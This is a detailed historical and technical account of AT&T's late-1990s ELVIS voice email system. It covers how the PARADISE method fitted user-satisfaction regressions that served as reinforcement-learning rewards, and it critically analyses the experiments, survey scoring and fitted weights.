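# Early dialogue agents trained by reinforcement learning on regression models of user satisfaction

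## Telephone dialogue systems and the search for a reward, before 1998

A spoken dialogue system is a computer program that talks with a person to get a task done, usually over the telephone. By the late 1990s callers could use such systems to find a restaurant, make travel arrangements, search classified advertisements for cars or listen to their email. Designers scripted what the systems said and decided, mostly by judgement and trial, when they would say it. Between 1997 and 2000 Marilyn Walker and her colleagues at AT&T's research laboratories tried to have a learning algorithm make some of those decisions. They had callers rate their calls to ELVIS, a telephone email system, and fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from measurements of each call. The system then learned using the formula's output as its reward.

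Researchers already had the learning algorithms, but they lacked a number that measured how well a conversation had gone. Most of the early work on the subject is about where to get one.

### How the systems worked

Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques*, lay out the usual chain of components in a dialogue system, and Walker, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2000), describes the version that ran at AT&T. The chain starts with a speech recogniser, which turns sound into words. Recognisers of the time needed a lot of help, so AT&T's designers gave theirs a separate grammar, or set of acceptable wordings, for each point in a call. After the question "Which sender?" it could match the names of senders and not much else. This grammar had to change during the call because the names depended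 on whose messages were in the mailbox.

Understanding rules then map the words onto a command. "Read my messages from Kim" becomes the read function, with Kim as the sender. The dialogue manager combines that command with a record of the call so far and selects what the system will say next, and a speech synthesiser turns the text of the reply into sound. (An email system needs synthesis for everything, since nobody can record in advance all the words that might turn up in a message.)

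Speech recognition was the least reliable part of telephone dialogue systems. The recogniser attached a confidence value to each result, and if the value fell below a threshold, the system said that it had not understood and asked again, which researchers call a rejection. A result above the threshold could still be wrong, and the system would continue as if it were right.

So designers faced a trade-off nearly everywhere. A system-initiative strategy asks for one item at a time and tells the caller what to say. This can be tedious, but it keeps answers short and predictable, which makes them easier for the recogniser to handle. A mixed-initiative strategy lets the caller state a whole request at once and offers help when problems arise. This can shorten calls, but it raises the risk of misunderstanding. Intuition is a poor guide to choosing between them, since Schatzmann and colleagues report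 that even expert users often prefer the more structured system.

Danieli and Gerbino compared two Italian train timetable systems but could not determine which was better, as Walker, Litman and colleagues recount in *PARADISE* (1997). When a caller asks for a train from Torino to Milano, one system checks what it has understood with yes-or-no questions before it moves on. The other includes what it has understood in its next question, for instance by asking when the caller wants to leave from Merano, and relies on the caller to correct any mistake. The checking system completed more transactions and produced fewer repairs, but its calls ran about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino had no way to tell whether the extra success was worth the extra time.

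Designers typically wrote a few strategies by hand, tried them on real users and kept the one that did best. As Schatzmann and colleagues point out, this took many subjects, and a caller could be satisfied or dissatisfied for any number of reasons. The order in which people tried the strategies could also bias the result. More testing of this kind would not have settled which strategy was best, because an evaluator who knew every success rate and call length exactly would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

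### A conversation as a decision problem

Suppose a caller needs to know where a meeting is, and Kim has left two messages, one of them about the meeting. The caller says "Read my messages from Kim". The system could start reading the first message, or it could list the two subjects and tell her what to say to hear each. Each option is a dialogue strategy, which is one way for the system to say or ask something at a point where it has a choice.

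The state is whatever the dialogue manager has on record when the system makes the choice, for example that it has the caller's name, that she wants to hear messages, that two messages match, and that the recogniser's confidence was high. A policy specifies which strategy the system uses in each state.

What happens next is partly luck. The caller may say "next", or say nothing, or ask for help, or say something perfectly clear that the recogniser garbles. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of this kind of situation. It consists of the states, the actions available in each (here, the dialogue strategies), the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to an assumption about those probabilities, which Walker states as

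$$\Pr(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \Pr(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots, s_0, a_0)$$

where *s* is a state, *a* an action, *r* a reward and *t* counts the steps of the call. In words, once you know the current state and the action, the earlier history of the call adds nothing to your prediction of what comes next. A designer can guarantee this by putting the entire history into the state. But then hardly any two calls would ever share a state, and nobody could estimate the probabilities from a realistic number of calls. In practice designers compress the history and accept that they may be throwing away something that mattered.

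Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy in such a process from experience of rewards. The central quantity is the utility, or Q-value, of a strategy in a state, which estimates the eventual reward of using that strategy there. For example, suppose that after the caller asks for Kim's messages, a call that goes smoothly is worth 10 and one that gets into a muddle is worth 4. If reading the first message at once leads to a smooth call eight times in ten, its utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. If listing the subjects leads to a smooth call six times in ten, its utility is 7.6, so the system should read the first message at once. The value of reaching this state is then 8.8, which can be used to calculate utilities one step earlier in the call, and so on back to the greeting.

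Those calculations are routine once somebody has supplied the 10 and the 4. Reinforcement learning had already had some success in backgammon, where the final number follows from who wins under the rules. A phone call about email has no winner, so its final number has to come from somewhere else.

### What to reward

Walker had run into this problem some years earlier. Her 1993 thesis, *Informational Redundancy and Resource Bounds in Dialogue*, concerned remarks whose content both speakers already know or could infer. People make such remarks all the time, which is puzzling if speech is a kind of action, because the action seems to have had its effect already. One explanation is that speakers have limited resources. Walker tested strategies in conversations between pairs of simulated agents, an approach she also used in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*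 (1996). She varied both the agents' limits and the way she scored their performance. Strategies that were suboptimal under one scoring rule could do very well under a rule that took the agents' limits into account.

If the best strategy depends on the scoring rule, no learning algorithm can find it until someone chooses the rule. Walker later said that, to her knowledge, she was the first to propose reinforcement learning for choosing dialogue strategies, and that her proposal depended on researchers first finding an appropriate performance function. She saw three obvious candidates for a simple reward but thought none was sufficient on its own.

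User effort, measured in minutes or turns, depends on the system, domain and task, so a five-minute call could be quick for one task and slow for another. Its relation to the other measures is also complicated. Making callers confirm every utterance adds effort and lowers satisfaction without necessarily raising task completion. A system rewarded only for short calls would do best by hanging up. Task completion does not account for effort, and it cannot help a learning algorithm choose between strategies if callers can finish the task under all of them, since every strategy then earns the same reward. Walker objected to using user satisfaction alone because it does not reflect whether the system helps people complete their task, which she considered necessary for success. She concluded that a method for deriving the performance function was needed before any optimisation.

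Other researchers simply picked a reward. In 1996, Biermann and Long proposed applying similar techniques to a tutor for students in their first programming class, a program that highlighted parts of a student's code and printed text about what was wrong. In the experiment they planned, as Walker describes it, the tutor would vary its style of instruction, and the reward would depend on how long the student took to respond. They assumed that a slower response meant a heavier cognitive load, and that a tutor should keep the load light. This reward was convenient because a computer can time responses without having to ask students anything. But a student may answer slowly because the explanation was confusing or because she is finally thinking about the problem, and response time alone can't be used to tell which.

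In a line of work that began in 1997, Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert left the system's designers to choose the objective. *Using Markov decision process for learning dialogue strategies* (1998) describes the design of a dialogue strategy as an optimisation problem that reinforcement learning and other methods can solve. Levin and colleagues expected this approach to bring objective evaluation as well as automatic design. They then had a travel planning system converse with a simulated user, a program that exchanged meanings with the system directly instead of speaking to it. The system learned to hold off querying the flight database until it had collected many of the traveller's constraints.

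Schatzmann and colleagues explain that collections of real calls are far too small to cover the possible states and strategies, and may not contain the best strategy at all. A simulated user can supply as many calls as the algorithm needs, including calls in which the system tries something no designer has tried. But the simulation has to respond as real people would, with their goals, memory and varying patience. It also can't report how satisfied it was, so the designer still has to define a good call. "Objective evaluation" in this setting means consistent evaluation by the designer's own standard. If the designer misjudges how much callers mind an extra question, the algorithm will optimise its strategy for that mistaken estimate.

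In related work, Mellish and colleagues (1998) optimised the texts of an interactive museum guide against experts' heuristics about good text plans, without testing the results on a user population. In all these projects, the system's builders, or experts they trusted, decided what good performance was.

### PARADISE

Walker chose to get the weights from callers. She developed the method, PARADISE (PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation), with Diane Litman, Candace Kamm and Alicia Abella at AT&T. Its simple causal model treats maximising user satisfaction, which stands in for usability, as the system's overall objective. Task success and dialogue costs both contribute to satisfaction. The costs cover efficiency, such as the number of turns and the elapsed time, and quality, such as how often the caller has to repair a misunderstanding.

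To measure task success, Walker and colleagues first represent the task as a table of attributes and values. In a simplified timetable task, the attributes are the departure city, the arrival city, whether the trip is in the morning or evening, and the departure time. The table lists what information the caller and the system must exchange but not how, so evaluators can use the same table for systems that talk in completely different ways. After each call, the evaluator compares the values exchanged with the correct ones.

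A raw percentage of correct values would flatter systems with easy tasks. If the only options are morning and evening, guessing gets you halfway. The team therefore used the kappa coefficient, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

*P(A)* is the proportion of values that match the correct ones, and *P(E)* is the proportion that would match by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The evaluator estimates *P(E)* by squaring each value's share of the correct answers and adding up the squares. In the team's invented example of 100 calls to each of two timetable systems, chance agreement is 0.079. System A gets 79.5 per cent of the values right, for a kappa of 0.777, and system B gets 59 per cent, for a kappa of 0.555.

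The team acknowledged that kappa has limitations. Pooling all the attributes in one calculation makes chance agreement look smaller and so inflates kappa. For the departure city alone, chance agreement is 0.265 and system A's kappa drops to 0.70. Kappa also doesn't measure whether some correct answers are more useful than others, such as an express train when a local one would also have met the request.

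Performance then combines success and costs:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot \mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Each *c* is a cost, such as the number of utterances, and each *w* is its weight. Alpha is the weight on task success. Kappa never exceeds 1, while a call might last 300 seconds, so their raw weights would not be comparable. 𝒩 therefore converts each value to a Z-score by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values typically spread around the average. In the team's example, calls average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9. A call of 23 utterances has a Z-score of (23 − 38.6) / 18.9 = −0.83, which means it is 0.83 standard deviations shorter than average. Once every measure is in this form, a bigger weight means a bigger contribution to the prediction.

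The weights come from linear regression. With a single measure, such as the number of repairs, each caller is a dot on a chart, with repairs on the horizontal axis and the satisfaction rating on the vertical axis. Linear regression finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the dots, and the slope of that line is the weight. With several measures, the same method gives each one a weight that describes how the rating changes with it when the others stay constant.

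R-squared describes how well the regression fits the ratings. If you knew nothing about a call, your best guess at its rating would be the average rating. R-squared is the share of the squared error in those guesses that the regression removes. It is 0 if the measures don't help and 1 if they predict every rating exactly.

Walker and colleagues illustrated all this with 16 imaginary callers, eight for each system.

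| Average per call | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 6) | 2 | 3.5 |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |

The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, with an R-squared of 0.92. These weights supplied the missing way to trade task success against repairs. System A's better task success adds about 0.10 to its score and its repairs subtract about 0.54, so it scores −0.44, against 0.44 for system B. However, the difference between the systems was only a trend by the usual statistical test, and the high R-squared means little because the data were invented. Later regressions on real callers' ratings of ELVIS had R-squared values below 0.40.

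The number of utterances dropped out of the formula because it added little once repairs were included. In this data, long calls nearly always had many repairs (the correlation was 0.91), so the regression could not separate the effects of the two. Callers may still have minded long calls, and a system whose calls were long for some other reason might annoy people in a way the formula would not capture.

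The formula also adds its terms, so a given number of extra repairs lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the caller got her train. The team assumed this because success and costs seemed to contribute independently, but they allowed that later data might require a more complicated formula. PARADISE is also in some tension with Walker's 1993 argument that satisfaction alone was not a good enough reward because it could overlook whether the task got done. Task success has its own term in PARADISE, but the weight of that term depends on how strongly success correlates with satisfaction. If callers were content with wrong answers, the regression would give success a low weight. PARADISE improves on the alternatives by making the trade-off explicit and not leaving it to the designer, but callers' ratings still determine the weights.

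### From a grade to a reward

The team built PARADISE to compare finished systems, but because evaluators can measure success and costs over part of a call, the 1997 paper also uses it to score two strategies for repairing a misunderstood departure city. The strategies score −0.28 and 0.45, and Walker and colleagues conclude that a system able to use either should choose the higher-scoring one. This assumes that weights fitted to whole calls also hold for parts of calls, which they say should be tested. They also note that once an evaluator has solved for the weights, the formula predicts satisfaction, so there is no further need to collect ratings. A learning algorithm could therefore get the score it needs for every call without a survey after each one.

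Walker, Fromer and Narayanan combined regression on user ratings with reinforcement learning in *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* (1998). Their method starts with a working system that chooses among several strategies, either at random or under the experimenters' control. People call it to carry out set tasks. The system logs each state and the strategy it used there, the experimenters measure task success and dialogue costs, and the callers rate their calls. A regression of the ratings on these measurements yields the performance function, which converts each call's measurements into a single value. That value becomes the utility of the call's final state, like the 10 or the 4 in the earlier example. Reinforcement learning then passes it back to the states where the system had a choice.

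The formula is the same as before, but a wrong weight in a reward changes what the system says to the next caller, whereas in an evaluation it only gives a system an undeserved grade. In 1997 the PARADISE team had urged caution about applying a fitted function to other systems or tasks, and the 1998 method fits a new one to the system's own callers. This required building an email system with real choices to make and finding a few dozen people willing to call it.

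## 1997 and 1998: ELVIS, its strategies and its users

The email system was ELVIS, short for EmaiL Voice Interactive System. The AT&T team began with a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person plays the part of the system. Six professionals who were away from their offices phoned this person to get their email. The study produced 15 conversations with about 1,200 utterances, according to *What Can I Say?* (Walker, Fromer and colleagues, 1998).

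The callers mostly wanted to hear their messages. In her MIT master's thesis, *Learning Optimal Discourse Strategies in a Spoken Dialogue System*, Fromer (1998) counted 67 requests to read a message, 13 to delete one and 6 to reply. People typically asked for a summary when they opened a folder and then picked out messages by sender or subject, so ELVIS offered both. The people in the study had rarely wanted to step through their messages, but ELVIS also offered "next" and "previous" because other telephone message systems worked that way. It could not delete or compose messages.

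At the start of a call, ELVIS asked for the caller's name and took about ten seconds to fetch her mail. She could then ask for a summary, ask to hear messages, switch between all her messages and only the new ones, or hang up. If she asked for messages from Kim, ELVIS put them in a temporary folder, and she said "I'm done here" to get back to the inbox. If she said it in the inbox, ELVIS asked whether she wanted to hang up. Fromer reports that this often confused people.

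When a caller said nothing for five seconds, ELVIS told her what she could say at that point. She could also ask for help, say "cancel" to undo the last step, or interrupt ELVIS while it was speaking ("barge-in"), which was important because emails can be long.

### The three choices

Most of ELVIS's behaviour was fixed, but the designers gave it alternatives at three points where they thought the best option wasn't obvious in advance. One task from the experiments shows all three. The caller pretends to be Susan, who is going straight to a meeting and expects a message from Kim with the time and place. Susan's inbox has six messages, two of them from Kim. The earlier one is about interviewing someone called Antonio, and the later one has the details of the meeting. Dana has sent a message with the subject "meeting today", but it only says that a colleague can't come.

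One choice was between the system-initiative strategy (SI) and the mixed-initiative strategy (MI). Under SI, ELVIS tells Susan how many messages she has and that she can say "read", "summarize" or "help". She says "read". ELVIS asks whether she wants to select by sender, subject or order of arrival, and she says "sender". It asks which sender, and she says "Kim". Under MI, ELVIS says "I've got your mail", and Susan can reply "Read me my messages from Kim".

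Speech recognition is much harder in the MI version. Walker, Hindle and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* that a single state in the MI version covers the functions of eight states in the SI version. The recogniser must therefore handle most commands at any time, including full sentences.

Since Kim has sent two messages, ELVIS also needs a strategy for reading them. All three of its reading strategies start by listing the two subjects:

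- **Read-First** goes straight on to read the message about Antonio. Susan has to say "next", or interrupt, to get to the meeting.
- **Read-Summary-Only** stops after the list. Susan has to work out what to say.
- **Read-Choice-Prompt** tells her that she can say "Interviewing Antonio" or "Meeting". She says "Meeting" and hears that it is at 10:00 in room 2D516.

The remaining choice comes up if Susan asks for a summary:

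- **Summarize-System** decides for her what to include. In the inbox it gives the number of messages from each sender, so she hears that two are from Kim. Inside Kim's folder it lists subjects, because a list of senders would tell her nothing.
- **Summarize-Both** gives senders and subjects together. Susan learns at once that Kim has written about a meeting, but she has to listen to a longer list.
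- **Summarize-Choice** asks whether she wants subjects, senders or both. If she says "subject", she finds out that there are two messages about a meeting today, but not which one is Kim's.

Walker explains that once ELVIS had used a strategy of a given type, it kept that strategy for the rest of the call to avoid confusing the caller. Each call therefore used one of 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible combinations of strategies, and the rating at the end of the call applied to that combination.

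### The first experiment

Twelve administrative assistants and researchers from unrelated fields tried ELVIS first, six with SI and six with MI. The team noticed that ELVIS was slow to respond and rewrote its connection to the email software. They then recruited 36 AT&T summer interns and randomly assigned half to SI and half to MI. Each intern made three calls, 108 in total. The interns had little experience with spoken interfaces, and many were not native speakers of English.

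Before each call, the intern read a web page with the task and some hints, then phoned ELVIS from the office. Each call required finding information in two messages. After playing Susan, the interns played Jeannie, who had to find out about any meetings and whether she needed to phone anyone, and Lawrence, who was waiting to hear about a discussion group and a missed call. After each call, they typed in what they had found, said whether they had completed the task (the measure called Comp) and filled in a survey.

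The team never placed the messages that callers needed among the first two in the inbox, so anyone who listened in order would waste time. They also left examples of what to say off the web pages, to keep the instructions identical for both versions and to measure how often callers asked ELVIS for help. This was reasonable for an experiment, but it put MI at a disadvantage. SI callers heard their options in nearly every prompt, while MI callers didn't get them from the web page or ELVIS's greeting. A real email service could have given its customers a list of commands.

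The team measured recognition by comparing recordings of callers with ELVIS's logs. "Read my messages from Kim" contains two concepts, the command and the sender, so it scored 0.5 if ELVIS recognized only "read". A call's mean recognition score (MRS) was the average of these scores.

### The survey

The survey asked about the call that the person had just made, in the hope of getting a separate judgement of each one.

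| Question about the call | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Was ELVIS easy to understand? | Five, from very easy to very difficult |
| Did ELVIS understand you? | Five, from almost never to almost always |
| Was it easy to find the message you wanted? | Five, from very easy to very difficult |
| Was the pace appropriate? | Five, from almost always too fast to almost always too slow |
| Did you know what you could say? | Five, from almost never to almost always |
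| How often was ELVIS slow to reply? | Five, from almost never to almost always |
| Did ELVIS work the way you expected? | Yes or no |
| How did it compare with touch-tone voice mail? | Five, from much better to much worse |
| Would you use it regularly when away from your desk? | Yes, maybe or no |

The user satisfaction score is the sum of the answers. Fromer says that the questions with five options scored 1 to 5, the one with "maybe" 1 to 3 and the yes-or-no question 1 or 2. Nine questions scored this way add up to between 9 and 40, but Fromer gives the range as 0 to 43, and Walker and colleagues give 0 to 33 in their 1998 paper on learning. In 2000 Walker described converting every answer to a scale from 1 to 5 and gave a range of 8 to 40. That range is right for eight questions, but she lists nine.

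The two 1998 ranges can't both be correct because they accompany the same average scores for SI and MI. This doesn't affect which strategy scored higher, but it makes it hard to judge how big a difference of a few points is.

The question about pace is also odd, because the best answer, "just right", is in the middle. If the scores followed the order of the options, a call with a perfect pace got 3 and a call that was almost always too fast or too slow could get 5. Fromer doesn't mention any special treatment for this question.

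### Faster calls, lower ratings

These are the averages for the interns' calls:

| Average per call | SI | MI |
|---|---|---|
| User turns | 25.9 | 17.6 |
| System turns | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Elapsed time (seconds) | 329 | 289 |
| Mean recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Timeouts | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Rejections | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Proportion reporting the task complete | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| User satisfaction score | 26.6 | 23.7 |

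MI was faster, but the SI callers were more satisfied. MI callers needed about a third fewer turns but took only 12 per cent less time, probably because the emails took just as long to read out and each timeout added five seconds of silence and a help message. Kappa, the measure of task success that corrects for chance, was almost the same for both strategies (0.81 for SI and 0.83 for MI), so task success doesn't explain the SI callers' higher satisfaction.

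Walker and colleagues report a p-value of .02 for the difference in satisfaction, meaning a gap at least this big would turn up about one time in fifty if the strategies made no difference. The test statistic printed next to it, an F of 23.59, would imply a p-value far below .001, so one of these numbers must be wrong, but the difference is significant by the usual standard either way.

Each person used only one version, so "users preferred SI" means that the 18 people who used SI gave higher ratings than the 18 who used MI. The earlier study, with 12 callers, found similar gaps in recognition (0.90 for SI and 0.72 for MI) and user turns (21.9 and 15.3), but no significant difference in satisfaction or elapsed time. With six callers per version, it could have detected only a large effect.

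Walker and colleagues think callers rated the faster system lower because they cared less about efficiency than about whether ELVIS understood them and behaved predictably. Recognition had the largest weight in their regression, and their analysis of individual commands makes the explanation fairly convincing. MI's main attraction was that callers could ask for messages by sender in one go, but ELVIS got the sender wrong 43 per cent of the time. It correctly understood MI callers 81 per cent of the time when they stepped through their messages in order, so they had a good reason to avoid asking by sender.

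Under SI, asking for messages by sender took at least three exchanges, but ELVIS understood the sender 76 per cent of the time and the subject 78 per cent, nearly as good as the 82 per cent for going in order. SI callers were most satisfied when they selected messages by sender or subject exactly twice, the number of messages each task required.

The designers expected summaries to make calls shorter and more pleasant, but calls with more summaries took longer (the correlation was 0.49) and got lower ratings. In the transcripts, when ELVIS misheard a name, callers would ask for another summary to check that they had said it correctly. Misunderstandings therefore probably caused both the extra summaries and the low ratings, and removing summaries would have left those callers with one less way to recover. Any method that turns correlations with satisfaction into a reward risks penalizing useful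 actions in this way.

In the earlier study, MI callers were also more likely than SI callers to find the pace too slow, even though they needed fewer turns. Walker and colleagues suggest that SI callers were kept busy answering small questions, while MI callers might have to wait for the email software after every request.

The experiment can't show how much of the gap in satisfaction came from poor recognition and how much from callers not knowing what to say, because the mixed-initiative (MI) and system-initiative (SI) versions differed in both respects. The team didn't test a system that listed the caller's options and still accepted full sentences, but they suggested repeating the comparison with a better recogniser.

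### Whether practice helped

The team had expected callers to prefer SI at first and MI by the third call, once they had learned what they could say. The earlier study gave some support for this. MI callers' average score on the question about knowing what to say rose from 2.3 out of 5 after the first call to 3.7 after the third, and the team thought MI would probably overtake SI with more practice.

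The interns did get better at using MI:

| Average per call | SI, call 1 | SI, call 2 | SI, call 3 | MI, call 1 | MI, call 2 | MI, call 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recognition score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Elapsed time (seconds) | 322 | 346 | 318 | 333 | 303 | 233 |
| System turns | 26.7 | 29.7 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 22.3 | 17.5 |
| Barge-ins | 3.6 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

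By the third call, the MI callers were finishing 85 seconds sooner than the SI callers. The SI callers did the same tasks and hardly sped up, so an easier third task can't explain the difference.

Yet the MI callers' satisfaction did not change significantly. It averaged 23.7 after the first call, 22.7 after the second and 24.4 after the third. Even the third-call average was below the SI callers' first-call average of 27.2. Walker and colleagues concluded that their prediction had failed.

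They also saw signs that SI callers better understood how ELVIS worked. SI callers said "cancel" more often, even though ELVIS misunderstood them less, perhaps because they knew where the command would take them. SI callers also interrupted more with each call, which suggests growing confidence, while MI callers interrupted less. Walker and colleagues suggest that the MI callers may have become less confident about what to say.

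I don't think the figures bear out that last point, however.

The MI calls were also getting shorter, so there was less to interrupt. MI callers barged in on about 16 per cent of system turns in the first call and 15 per cent in the third. The rate for SI callers doubled, from 13 to 26 per cent.

Three calls is also little practice for a system people might use every day. Walker and colleagues recommended a longer study of daily users, since experts might still come to prefer MI.

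### The second experiment

The second experiment compared the strategies for reading and summarising. The callers were 31 MIT students, and ELVIS used SI throughout. Each student made a tutorial call with step-by-step instructions before doing the three tasks, and used a different version of ELVIS for each task.

The papers report 124 dialogues from this experiment. That total almost certainly includes the tutorial calls, because the 31 callers would have made only 93 calls at three each, but exactly 124 at four each. Fromer's regression used 232 dialogues, these 124 plus the interns' 108, so calls in which students were following instructions seem to have helped determine the reward. Walker's 2000 paper reports 219 dialogues from 73 callers, or exactly three each. That count excludes tutorial calls, but it includes six more callers than the two experiments had together.

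Fromer gives these averages:

| Average per call | Read-First and Summarize-System | Read-Summary-Only and Summarize-Choice | Read-Choice-Prompt and Summarize-Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time (seconds) | 345 | 312 | 370 |
| Mean recognition score | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Proportion reporting the task complete | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| User satisfaction score | 28.9 | 27.3 | 28.4 |

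Once again the fastest calls got the lowest ratings, though the differences in satisfaction are smaller than the one between SI and MI.

The measures of objective task success are less reliable than they look. Fromer concluded from kappa that the students found their tasks harder than the interns had. But she gives the interns' kappa as 0.90 for SI and 0.91 for MI, whereas Walker and colleagues give 0.81 and 0.83 for the same calls. With the lower figures, kappa would differ little between the experiments. Fromer's answer key also has Susan's meeting at 10:30, although the time in Kim's message is 10:00.

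In the logs, when a folder held several messages, students fell silent until the timeout eight times more often with Read-Summary-Only than with Read-Choice-Prompt, and more than twice as often with Read-First as with Read-Summary-Only. The likely reason is that only Read-Choice-Prompt told them how to pick a message. But ELVIS rejected what students said three times more often with Read-Choice-Prompt and Read-First than with Read-Summary-Only, and Fromer could not explain why.

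A more serious problem is that each version of ELVIS may have paired one reading strategy with one summary strategy. Each column of the table lists one of each, with a single set of averages for both. The averages for Read-First and Summarize-System would be identical on every measure only if they came from the same calls. If the strategies were paired, the students tried three of the nine possible combinations, and a high rating for Read-First could have been due to the summaries that came with it.

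## The performance functions fitted to ELVIS users' ratings

The AT&T team fitted the performance function several times as more ELVIS calls came in, and published four versions between 1997 and 2000. All four give speech recognition the most weight, but the penalty for long calls differs between versions, and two versions give ELVIS a higher score when it fails to understand.

### How the team fitted a formula

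For each of the interns' 108 calls, the team had ten measurements: kappa, Comp, user turns, system turns, elapsed time, MRS, timeouts, help requests, barge-ins and rejections. Comp was 1 if the caller reported completing the task and 0 if not. Walker and colleagues first converted all the measures to Z-scores. They then ran a regression with a wide range of measures to see which ones made a significant difference to the prediction. Only Comp, MRS and elapsed time did. A second regression on those three gave the formula that appears in both of the team's 1998 papers:

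$$\text{Performance} = 0.21\,\mathcal{N}(\text{Comp}) + 0.47\,\mathcal{N}(\text{MRS}) - 0.15\,\mathcal{N}(\text{elapsed time})$$

An average call scores 0. If two calls have the same Comp and elapsed time but one has an MRS one standard deviation higher, the formula predicts a satisfaction score 0.47 standard deviations higher for that call.

These weights are fairly imprecise estimates. Walker and colleagues report a t-statistic for each, which is the weight divided by its standard error, so the standard errors are about 0.08. Within two standard errors, the weight on MRS could plausibly be anything from 0.31 to 0.63, and the weight on Comp anything from 0.05 to 0.37. The range for elapsed time just includes zero. Its p-value is .07, above the usual cut-off of .05, although the team counted it as significant.

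The true ranges are probably wider, because the regression treats the 108 calls as independent. The calls came from 36 people who made three each, and someone who rates one call harshly will tend to rate the others harshly too.

The formula's R-squared was 0.38, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62 between predicted and actual scores. Its typical error is 79 per cent as large as if you guessed the average every time, so it is a rough guide to any single call. This matters less for learning because the algorithm averages over many calls, and errors that affect all strategies equally will tend to cancel out. But averaging won't remove errors tied to one strategy. If callers dislike being asked how they want their summary, and none of the measures reflects that, the formula will overrate every call in which ELVIS asks.

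### The four formulas compared

The earliest formula was fitted to the ratings of the 12 people who tried ELVIS before the interns did. For her thesis, Fromer pooled the calls from both later experiments, because she thought the largest and most varied set would give the most general formula. Walker fitted the last formula for her 2000 paper. She divided the counts of rejections, barge-ins and similar events by the number of utterances in the call, since longer tasks produce more of these events. A dash means the measure is not in the formula.

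| | 1997 | 1998 | Thesis (1998) | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues in the regression | 36 | 108 | 232 | 197 |
| MRS | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Comp | – | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Elapsed time | – | −0.15 | −0.34 | – |
| User turns | −0.32 | – | – | – |
| System turns | – | – | 0.26 | – |
| Rejections | – | – | 0.20 | 0.15 (rate) |
| Barge-ins | – | – | −0.10 | −0.09 (rate) |
| R-squared | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

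Walker's training set had 219 dialogues, but the test statistic printed with her formula implies that only 197 went into the regression. She doesn't explain the difference, but the other 22 may have lacked a survey answer or a measurement.

MRS has the largest weight in every formula, and Comp has about half the weight of MRS in the three later ones. The 1997 formula has no term for task success. As Walker and colleagues point out, the first 12 callers completed the task in 33 of 36 calls, and a measure that hardly varies can't account for differences in ratings. The missing term therefore isn't evidence that these callers didn't care about task success.

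The three later formulas share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Fromer's 232 dialogues include the interns' 108, and Walker's set very likely includes most of the same calls. The 1997 formula is a more independent check, because its 12 callers contributed no data to the 1998 formula or the one in the thesis. In both the 1997 and 1998 formulas, recognition matters most and long calls lower satisfaction somewhat, though one measures length in turns and the other in seconds.

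Some of the weight on MRS was also inevitable, because MRS measures how well ELVIS understood the caller, and one of the nine survey questions that make up the total asks about that. The measures also don't include which version of ELVIS the caller used. SI callers had better recognition, but they also heard their options in nearly every prompt. If the prompts made them happier, part of the weight on MRS would reflect the prompts. Walker and colleagues interpret their result similarly, suggesting that what callers disliked was the behaviour that goes with poor recognition, such as error messages and silences when they didn't know what to say.

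The efficiency terms are the least stable part of the fitted functions. In the thesis, elapsed time has more than twice the negative weight it has in the 1998 paper, and system turns have a positive weight, so more turns raise predicted satisfaction. Fromer called this weight "nonintuitive" and suggested that it might reflect a trade-off with other terms.

She was probably right. Long calls usually have many turns, so the regression can separate the effects of time and turns only from calls that are unusually long or short for their number of turns. A call that is one standard deviation above average on both measures scores −0.34 + 0.26 = −0.08, so long calls still score slightly lower. The standard errors of these two weights, about 0.11 and 0.13, are the largest in the formula, as expected when two measures are hard to separate. In a formula that Fromer fitted to the same calls for scoring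 individual states, which leaves out elapsed time, the weight on system turns is −0.09.

A positive weight on turns at a fixed elapsed time could also mean that callers prefer a faster exchange. ELVIS took a turn every 11.7 seconds on average with the SI interns and every 13.3 seconds with the MI interns, who were less satisfied. But the MIT students' calls were slower still, at 14 to 16 seconds per turn, and the students gave the highest ratings. This preference may explain some of the weight within the first experiment, but it doesn't explain the differences between the two experiments.

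Walker doubted that elapsed time and number of turns would mean the same thing for a different task, and her 2000 formula includes neither. It fit users' ratings no worse without them, which suggests that these efficiency measures had added little.

### Why rejections raise the score

The formulas in the thesis and the 2000 paper both give calls with more rejections a higher score. It is hard to see why callers would rate those calls more highly, since a rejection makes them repeat themselves.

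In the raw averages, callers using the mixed-initiative version had more rejections than those using the system-initiative version and were less satisfied. Rejections get a positive weight only when the regression compares calls with the same mean recognition score and the same values for the other measures in the formula. The question is why, of two calls with equally good recognition, the one with more rejections would get the better rating.

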